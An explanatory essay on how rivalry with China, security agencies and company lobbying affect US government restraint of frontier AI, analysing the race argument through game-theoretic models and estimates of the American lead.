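# How rivalry with China, national-security officials and lobbying affect government restraint of frontier AI

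## What governments could restrain, and the race argument against it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. A model that counts as frontier AI one year may not count the next. Some writers, such as Hatz (2025) in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, use the term for highly capable models that could have dangerous capabilities. The dangerous capabilities US officials mostly have in mind are helping with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

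Restraint here means any measure a government takes for safety reasons to slow, limit, delay or halt the development or release of frontier AI models. Three pressures affect that decision. Officials fear that a rival state will pull ahead, security agencies have their own aims, and companies with a lot of money at stake lobby. For American officials, the rival is nearly always China. Most frontier developers are American, so much of the argument takes place in Washington.

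### What a government could limit

One way governments could restrain frontier AI is to control the supply of inputs, above all the specialised chips that train and run the models. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them treat advanced chips much as arms controllers treat fissile material, as a chokepoint that a government can monitor. In the United States, the Commerce Department can use export controls to require a licence for the sale of AI chips to specified countries. These controls apply only to exported chips, so they do not limit what an American company trains at home.

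A government could also limit automated AI research, the use of AI systems to design and train their successors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how AI systems could speed up AI research, producing better systems that speed it up further, until the loop runs away into an "intelligence explosion". Such a limit would regulate how companies develop their models, and the natural body to impose it is a legislature. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt (override with a federal rule) state laws on how developers build models (Gold, 2026, *The White House just laid out how it wants to regulate AI*, CNN). If Congress agreed, no state could set such a limit, and the decision would be left to Congress.

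Of the possible forms of restraint, Washington has come closest to delaying releases. In a pre-release review, government experts examine a model before its developer makes it available. Two agencies conduct these reviews. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has agreements with major developers to test their models before release for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, runs classified benchmarks under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order authorises no mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to the text quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously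 Shelved AI Executive Order*.

A power to halt would go further and let officials stop a training run or withdraw a model already in use. The June order creates no such power, and Congress would have to grant an express one. After the November 2026 elections, Londono (2026) wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that incoming members had an appetite for AI regulation, but that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the possibility of a veto as a check on heavy-handed rules.

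Limits on use restrict what people do with a model, rather than the model itself. Authority over use is divided among states and federal agencies. Some states have passed laws against misleading deepfakes and discrimination in hiring. Federal regulators cover their own sectors, and in the March framework the White House asked Congress to keep this sector-by-sector approach and not create a single rule-maker for AI. Federal agencies can also set terms when they buy AI. Overall, the federal government has binding power over chip exports but relies mostly on voluntary arrangements for models that companies build in the United States.

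### The race argument

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, describes the case against restraint before criticising it. On this view, the United States must not slow down because China will not, and if the United States slowed alone, an authoritarian government might build history's most powerful technology. The full argument requires four premises.

1. The rival will not slow down.
2. Restraint at home costs the lead.
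3. Losing the lead is worse than the risk that restraint would reduce.
4. No agreement with the rival can be checked.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that a country that slows down alone falls behind. Premise 3 implies that this loss outweighs the benefit of slowing down. Premise 4 rules out the obvious alternative, that both countries slow down together. Without premise 4, the argument still counts against slowing down alone, but it becomes a reason to negotiate.

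The argument took official form in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), whose cover reads "Winning the Race". Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, wrote on the day of its release, 23 July 2025, that the Plan framed AI dominance as a foundation of national security. The Plan begins by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance". The White House wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits, and that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It told agencies that award AI-related funding to consider whether a state's AI rules might be an obstacle. The Plan therefore states premises 2 and 3 explicitly. Its introduction assumes premise 1 and does not address premise 4.

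David Sacks, who signed the Plan as Trump's adviser on AI, made the same argument more briefly in June 2026, after leaving office. He was opposing an "FDA for AI", a body that would approve models roughly as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts," he said, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

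How much a restraint would reduce the US lead over China depends on the kind of restraint. The June order provides for a review of up to 30 days. On Sacks's figures, one of several estimates of the lead, a full 30-day review would use between a ninth and a sixth of it, but only if the developer did nothing else in the meantime. More likely, the developer would continue training its next model, so the review would delay customers' access by a month but set research back by less. A cap on computing power or automated research would reduce the lead for as long as the cap lasted and China did not adopt a similar one.

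Defence analysts support premises 1 and 4. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) argues that China knows it is behind in foundation models and hardware, and so gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. Its analysts also think arms control is the wrong template, because inspectors can count and cap missiles, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability and states compete over its inputs, such as chips, factories and talent. This seems right about software but less so about chips, which are physical objects that an inspector could track, though counting them would not reveal what anyone trains on them. The White House itself proposed in the Plan to explore location checks on advanced chips, to make sure they are not in countries of concern. Not everyone who talks of a race rules out a deal. Before Trump's 2026 meeting with Xi Jinping, Sacks thought the two countries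 might find common ground on AI, as Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground* reported.

The race argument probably depends most on premise 3, which compares two dangers whose size nobody knows. Rendall and his co-authors count three dangers in a race: the rival may win, the race may set off a war, and humanity may lose control of the resulting systems. Loss of control would harm the winner too, so a lead offers no protection from it. A defender of the race argument can answer that a rival in front would run the same technical risks, perhaps with less care, so falling behind adds a danger without removing one. That answer holds only if the rival would press on, as premise 1 claims.

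In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) breaks the argument down differently. He accepts that there is a race but says three other things must be true for deregulation to be worthwhile: a lead won through speed has to last, rules have to slow developers down, and the extra speed has to make the country safer on balance. He denies all three. The first condition is a useful addition, because premise 3 is much weaker if rivals catch up within months and the winner has given up its safeguards for a brief advantage. But such a short lead is also a problem for Abiri, because a pause of a few months would be enough to lose it.

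### Pressures that work in both directions

Fear of China has been used to argue both for and against government restrictions on AI. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release, ran a campaign website with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The same fear led the Biden administration to impose chip controls in October 2022. It is also a reason to test American models. The White House argued in the Plan that because the United States leads, the risks in American frontier models are likely to be a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon possess.

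Security officials both want frontier AI and worry about it. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and a large customer has little reason to want its suppliers slowed down. But the NSA also now measures what new models can do in cyberattacks. An agency can use such early access to protect the public or to support its own operations, so wanting a review does not show which purpose it has in mind.

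Company lobbying is just as mixed. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan, to support requests ranging from faster data-centre construction to looser copyright rules. Dario Amodei, the head of its competitor Anthropic, has also invoked China, but to argue for tighter chip controls. Anthropic backs a political group, Public First Action, whose leader complained that the White House's March framework had no substance. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, wants to sell more of them to China, and 80,000 Hours points out that some of the most vocal people on the race have sided with it. Vice President Vance, meanwhile, has argued that onerous rules would themselves "unfairly benefit incumbents". Much of this history comes from the publication Transformer, which discloses that its main funder also financed several of the groups that shaped Biden's chip policy.

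A leader who wants restraint without losing the lead has to bargain both with the rival and at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this in 1988 as a two-level game, in which a deal is possible only on terms that the foreign counterpart and domestic legislators, agencies and companies will all accept. Statements meant for one audience also reach the other. When the Action Plan came out, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said that its first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. In Washington, conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders in 2026 for sharing a platform with two Chinese scientists, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. At about the same time, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the US and Chinese governments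 were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent in the lead.

### The dispute over the word "race"

Many scholars dislike the term "arms race" for competition in AI. Hatz found that the researchers in her review tend to agree that the competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a particular weapon, although they allow that its military uses may include one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, made an early version of this argument in *The Algorithms of August* (2018), which argues that software with so many uses is closer to electricity than to battleships and will lead to many arms races among many countries. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) calls the idea of a single arms race a mistake that creates risks of its own.

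Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, examined the dangers of both the race narrative and an actual race, including cut corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. If officials in one country announce a race and remove safeguards to win it, officials in the other have reason to hurry, and their hurry then seems to prove the first group right. Ó hÉigeartaigh renewed the argument in harsher terms in 2025. In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he calls the story of a US–China race for global dominance largely a fiction. He writes that its promoters are nearly all Western, that many of them stand to gain from it, and that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks) is mainly between American companies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's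 co-authors, also denies that a US–China race is under way. What Beijing wants remains an open empirical question.

Defenders of the race argument reply that the rivalry is real, whatever anyone calls it. In *AI and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. Even critics concede much of this. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, calls the competition with China real and its risks genuine, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted in their original paper that the rhetoric "reflects real shifts in strategy". If talk of a race is self-fulfilling, a government that takes up the issue late may face a rival that is now hurrying, and it gains little from learning that its predecessors' speeches were partly to blame.

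But the four premises do not follow from the fact that the rivalry is real. Two countries can compete hard over a technology for decades without reaching a point where one of them wins, as they do over electricity or engines, and a few months' delay is then an ordinary disadvantage. Those months become decisive if the first country to reach some threshold gains a lasting advantage over everyone else. Members of the Biden administration took that possibility seriously. The Trump administration has been less consistent. Its adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction", and Sacks has described victory as a world that runs on American technology. If victory means market share, it is harder to see why each month of delay should count so heavily against a safety review.

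People can also invoke a race sincerely, or out of habit, without much effect on what a government does. Five questions help show how much the argument mattered in a given case: who wanted restraint, who opposed it, how either side invoked the rival, what security officials did (which may differ from what they said in public), and what the government decided.

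## Models of the race: when slowing down pays

The third premise of the race argument is that losing the lead is worse than the risk that restraint would reduce. This compares a political defeat with a possible catastrophe. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It can show how high the risk has to be before slowing down serves a state's own interest, and what that state has to believe about its rival, but it cannot measure either the defeat or the catastrophe.

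People who think a race is unavoidable usually have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither competed. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, finds this structure in the familiar claim that "if we don't build it, then they will", and disputes it. The usual alternative is the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each wants to hunt the stag if the other does too. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic scenarios for testing AI models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. Restraint on frontier AI has elements of both games, and which one applies depends on the size of the payoffs.

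### A worked game

The numbers in the following game are illustrative, not estimates. Two states each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to restrain their AI developers or race. Winning is worth 1 to a state, parity 0.6, losing 0.2, and a catastrophe that ruins both states 0. If both make the same choice, they end at parity, and if only one races, it wins. The risk of catastrophe is 2% if both restrain and r if either races. Because catastrophe is worth 0, a state's expected payoff is the value of winning, parity or losing times the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

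| One state's choice | Rival's choice | Expected payoff | At r = 10% | At r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrain | 0.98 × 0.6 | 0.588 | 0.588 |
| Race | Restrain | (1 − r) × 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Restrain | Race | (1 − r) × 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Race | Race | (1 − r) × 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

At r = 10% this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (0.90 rather than 0.588) or races (0.54 rather than 0.18). So both race and get 0.54 each, less than the 0.588 each would get if both held back.

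When the risk r exceeds 41.2% (so 1 − r is below 0.588), restraint becomes the better reply to a restrained rival. Mutual restraint is then stable, since neither state gains by breaking it alone, and the game is a stag hunt. But mutual racing is also stable. Against a rival that races, racing is always three times as good as restraint (0.6 against 0.2), because the rival's racing already creates the whole risk and restraint does not reduce it.

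In a stag hunt, then, the better choice depends on how far a state trusts its rival. Let p be the chance that the rival secretly races. At r = 50%, restraint has an expected payoff of 0.588(1 − p) + 0.10p, and racing has one of 0.50(1 − p) + 0.30p. Restraint is better when 0.288p is less than 0.088, which means when p is below about 31%. This threshold is 15% at r = 45% and 54% at r = 60%.

The same numbers can produce a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival less safe, and the rival responds in kind. Suppose r is 50% and both governments prefer mutual restraint, but one of them puts the chance of cheating at 35%. It races as a precaution. The other finds out and races too, and both end up with 0.30, even though neither wanted to dominate anyone. Rendall and colleagues expect an intense security dilemma if officials come to believe that the first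 state to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could rule the rest. They add that two governments can easily reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

The 41% threshold does not depend on the value of losing, because a state facing a restrained rival is choosing between winning and parity. The value of losing matters only if the rival might cheat. If losing is worth 0 instead of 0.2, the tolerable chance of cheating at r = 50% falls from 31% to 23%. The third premise therefore gives a state a strong reason to find out what its rival is doing, but much less reason to race against a rival that really has slowed down.

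### Why rivals cut corners

The worked game takes the risk r as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) derives it from the competition itself. Most later models descend from the paper's model.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than cutting safety does.

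When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, the extra risk of disaster multiplied by the 1/n chance that the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if s is at its maximum.

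With μ = 2 and enmity e = 1, two teams choose full safety and there is no disaster. Five teams choose a safety level of s = 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60%. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it gives less weight to the risk it adds by reducing safety, while its gain from doing so is unchanged. If enmity between the five teams falls by half, the probability of disaster drops to 20%, because each team minds losing to a rival less.

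Less intuitively, more information can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams at one setting of μ and e, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a disaster risk of 0% when the teams know nothing, 33% when each knows its own capability, and 42% when both know everything. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. A leader that can see a close rival cuts its own safety until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to compete, and it cuts more when the rival is closer. But where enmity is low and skill counts for little, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability (42% against 56% at μ = 1 and e = 0.5). And if teams know only their own capability, adding more teams can reduce the risk when μ is high.

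This result suggests a drawback to publishing estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI models, since news that the gap is small gives the leader a reason to be less careful. But the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once and cannot respond to what they see. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

### Three models from 2026

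At a 15% risk of catastrophe, the worked game is a prisoner's dilemma, partly because catastrophe has a payoff of 0, only a little below the 0.2 for defeat. If the payoff for catastrophe were −2 or slightly less, mutual restraint would be stable even at 15%.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing removes that risk but makes the state less likely to win. The model sets the value of a safe win at 1 and allows the harm from losing control to be greater. The other variables are the capability gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, and uncertainty over whether superintelligence is possible.

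Different parameter values produce four "worlds". In the first, both states race, and in the second, each pauses whatever the other does. The third is a stag hunt, in which each pauses if it trusts the other to do so. In the fourth, the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty, a mutual pause is stable in the model once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. A state would pause alone only if losing control were about 8.9 times as bad. With twice the uncertainty, the thresholds fall to roughly 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can be sure that racing would win.

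So self-interest can favour a moratorium, as Roussel and colleagues claim, if governments think losing control is sufficiently worse than defeat. But the pause in their model is unusually attractive, because it brings safety to 100%, the delay does no harm, and one of the two states still wins. Under the open-ended prohibition that campaigners want, neither state would win. Roussel and colleagues are also selective in their evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control. They list the safety summits and institutes of 2023 and 2024 but leave out Washington's turn towards "Winning the Race" in 2025. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a prohibition.

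In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that respond to each other over time, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. The risk rises, or at least does not fall, as that firm gets further above it. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a rate β.

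The outcome depends on the hazard from racing. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, which means slowing to the pace of safety. If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer stable. Between these limits, either can happen. The lower limit is the extra profit growth both firms get by racing together, and the upper limit is what one firm gets by racing when it also counts what it gains at its rival's expense. In one of their examples, the limits are 0.5 and 1 and the hazard is 0.9. A leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then finds that the rival keeps racing, earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout, which is enough to deter it from slowing down.

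Fudenberg and Koh view information more favourably than Armstrong and colleagues do. In their model, a firm that sees its rival cheat can punish it, which is impossible when each team moves only once. If firms hide their newest models for a time before deployment, a cheat can build up a lead before its rival notices, so at intermediate levels of hazard pacing survives only if the delay is short. If the hazard is below the lower limit, the firms race however much they know about each other.

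The most important assumption is that the safety threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do, so waiting always improves safety. If safety researchers can learn only from the newest models, a pause improves safety less. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms lose only their profits in a disaster, which, as they point out, makes pacing less attractive. A government that cared about its citizens would have more reason to slow down than the firms in the model.

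*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much faster companies develop AI when they compete than they would under a rule binding all of them. In the model, three labs divide their computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. The first lab to build AI that surpasses human scientists is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. In the main scenario, competing labs put half their computing power into capability research and reach AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the labs would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be 6%.

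The difference comes from what each lab counts when deciding whether to wait another month. Under a common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, enough to offset receiving the money a month later. A lab acting alone needs a reduction of 8.3 points. It counts only a third of the danger it creates, which raises the threshold to 0.75 points, and the other 7.5 points offset its lower odds of winning the prize if it waits. Audits do not change this calculation, so Gan concludes that the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and auditors, leaves the speed of development unchanged. If every lab raised the share of computing power it gave to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, because the labs would also put more into capability research. A lab that adopted the slow pace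 alone would achieve 27% of the risk reduction of a common rule.

The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The 75% is an input that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At 25%, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed, so the model cannot be evidence that they do. The model also has no foreign competitor. The common rule adds 51 months to development, but the American lead over China is only six to nine months, even by Sacks's figures. Gan's milder version, with a maximum delay of 12 months, still carries a 47% risk and would also use up that lead if China did not slow down.

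RAND, a research organisation that advises governments, published two further models in 2026. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, combined the prisoner's dilemma with the stag hunt, according to Roussel and colleagues, and included the returns that states earn before AGI arrives. Root, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that adding risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

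### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took the opposite view from most of these modellers and recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Advocates of such a project, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, in which case it would be intolerable to let an authoritarian rival get it first.

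A month later *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepted that assumption and argued that it makes racing self-defeating. A government with a decisive advantage could disarm even a nuclear power, so its rivals would have good reason to attack its AI project before it succeeded. The United States could avoid this danger if China did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, but energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would reveal an effort of that size. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety. If Chinese spies could steal the results, the American lead would disappear, and if they could not, China would have more reason to use force.

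Katzke and Futerman see two further barriers. For one project to overpower every military on earth, AI would probably have to improve extremely fast, and that is when people are most likely to lose control of it. If the United States did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming power over other Americans as over foreigners, so the project could end the democracy it was meant to defend.

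Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, on the reading their text requires. These payoffs are extreme, since in the worked game racing alone would be worth a fifth as much as mutual restraint only if r were about 88%. Katzke and Futerman say that a mild preference for restraint would be enough, which is true in a stag hunt if each state trusts the other. But another of their examples shows how easily trust fails. Suppose the United States puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10%, and the chance that China will build one if America does not at 20%. If it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it will build its own.

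Many people would reject that last comparison. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who said of the first atomic test that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than risk ending mankind. They do not rely on his view, because they think states can cooperate for selfish reasons. A way to bring the 20% below 10% would change the American calculation, and Katzke and Futerman look to verification to provide it. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That claim was always questionable, and it looks weaker now that companies train their most capable models for ordinary customers.

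A supporter of the Commission would do better to accept these dangers and argue for a more limited lead. Katzke and Futerman consider a sudden, decisive advantage, which makes racing deadly, and a gradual one, which rivals can match. Much of Washington seems to expect an AI lead between the two, which would be valuable in war and trade but would not let the United States disarm China. Katzke and Futerman's argument does not rule out competing for such a lead, and they say that seeking a general technological advantage need not involve a race to superintelligence. But such a lead would not justify a Manhattan Project.

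War could also break out without anyone gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues worry that a race would encourage states, especially weaker ones that were falling behind, to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. They report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If Fearon is right, states have less to gain from winning the race, and less reason to attack a rival's project, than Aschenbrenner thinks. Even then, governments might wrongly fear losing their deterrent, which could make them quick to fire in a crisis.

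### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could keep rivalry over AI stable. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expected states to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI, first with spying and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with strikes on data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They thought a Manhattan Project for AI would invite such sabotage, and that states that understood this would not start one.

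The idea is attractive because it needs less trust than a treaty, since each state enforces restraint for itself. But in the worked game, sabotage has to do more than stop the project to deter racing. At r = 10%, a state that races alone expects a payoff of 0.90, and a state that restrains expects 0.588. If a successful attack only restored parity, racing would still be worth trying, because the racer would end up no worse off than if it had never started. If the attack instead left the racer in the loser's position, with a payoff of 0.2 and the 2% background risk, the threat would deter racing only if the attack had at least a 44% chance of success.

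One objection is that nobody knows where the line is. A state has to recognise a bid for dominance early enough to stop it, and Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. A model that a company keeps private could cross the line before anyone outside the company knew. Defenders can answer that large data centres are hard to hide, which is also why Katzke and Futerman think a secret project would fail. This answer applies well to projects that need enormous computing power but poorly to advances in software.

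Escalation is the more serious problem. Before the proposal appeared, Katzke and Futerman had treated the same attacks as a likely route to war. A government that loses a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars may well retaliate, and a false alarm could start a conflict over a project that was no threat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, and build data centres away from cities. These measures would limit the damage from an attack but might also make one more tempting. The threat of sabotage probably works best alongside an agreement, as a punishment for cheating. Fudenberg and Koh mention using it this way to sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

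### A state is not one actor

All these models simplify. Most allow only two players, and many allow only two choices, but governments often consider small restraints, such as a 30-day review before release, rather than a moratorium. Roussel and colleagues suggest that adding a third option, in which a state keeps developing AI but with more attention to safety, might reveal cases where that option is best.

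The models also assume that everyone agrees on the risk. In the worked game, mutual restraint is stable only if both governments believe r is above 41%. If American officials believe it is 50% and Chinese officials believe it is 10%, the Americans are in a stag hunt and the Chinese are in a prisoner's dilemma. The Americans then have good reason not to trust a Chinese promise of restraint, even if they believe China would be better off keeping it. Advisers within a single government can also disagree about the risk of catastrophe. They may then be describing different games, and intelligence about the rival won't settle their dispute.

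The most important omission in these models is that a state is not one actor. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the people inside a state play "countless nested games" of their own, and that a party facing an election every four years may act against the country's long-term interest. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that such short-term thinking makes restraint harder, since players who care less about the future are harder to keep from racing.

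A company's payoffs can differ from the state's. Suppose a leading developer would lose most of its profits if it had to share the market, so it values parity at only 0.3 and winning at 1. It would want to race against a restrained rival until r reached about 71%. When r is between 41% and 71%, the state would gain from keeping an agreement, but the developer would gain from breaking it. The developer can then lobby officials by telling them that the rival is cheating. This is effective because, at r = 50%, it only has to raise their suspicion above 31%. Security agencies may need less persuading. An agency whose job is to prevent defeat might value losing at 0, and so give up on restraint once its suspicion reached 23%.

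## Whether China would overtake if the United States slowed

The first two premises of the race argument are that China will not slow down and that American restraint would give up the lead. They suggest that the United States loses a month of its lead for every month it pauses. It would lose less if part of China's progress depends on American progress, because a pause would then slow China too. A government weighing restraint therefore needs to know how long the American lead is and how much of China's progress depends on American progress.

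### How long the lead is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch compares models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day, it counts the time since an American model first beat the best Chinese score by more than one point. The gap was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. When the data end in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the gap was about eight months.

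These scores are less precise than the average suggests. Epoch rated Qwen3-Max, a leading Chinese model from Alibaba, at 145.3 points, with an uncertainty range of 139.8 to 153.2. A score at the top of that range would have put it ahead of GPT-5, then the best American model.

Epoch also dates most models by their public release. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, argued in December 2026 that this understates the US lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk's writer personally estimates that this adds two months, which would increase the lead from Epoch's seven months to nine.

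Other measurements of the gap from 2026 range from almost zero to about eight months, partly because they compare different things. NDTV reported that the UK AI Security Institute found Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four to seven months behind closed frontier models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US testing body, examined only DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind, with the gap widening, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The model ranked lower in CAISI's private tests than in DeepSeek's own report, perhaps because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. But The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda, and notes that an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis shows a steady gap.

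The gap between Chinese and American models also varies by skill. CAISI found DeepSeek's model nearly level with American models in mathematics but well behind in cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, claimed that its Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, but a joint US–UK government assessment put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Chris McGuire at the Council on Foreign Relations.

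Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models are usually smallest when they compare scores rather than dates. Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference at 6%, down from 10–15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. Stanford's AI Index suggests that Chinese models have largely closed the gap in quality, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Neither finding can be converted into months, because the last few points can take a long time to gain on a test where the best models are close to full marks.

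Releases also come in bursts, so the gap narrows when a Chinese lab releases a model and widens when an American lab does. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model at 47, though Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a possible gap of up to nine months.

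All the estimates in months measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese ones are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is how long China will take to reach today's frontier. The forward-looking gap matters more for a pause, but it is harder to estimate because it depends on future chips, talent and methods. If Chinese labs make the same progress more slowly than American labs did, they will take more than seven months to close a seven-month gap.

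### How a follower gains from the leader

Distillation is one reason Chinese labs might be slower on their own. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models, as Black Forest Labs did when it distilled its best image generator into smaller versions (CNAS, 2026). The dispute is over adversarial distillation, in which a developer copies a competitor's model without permission.

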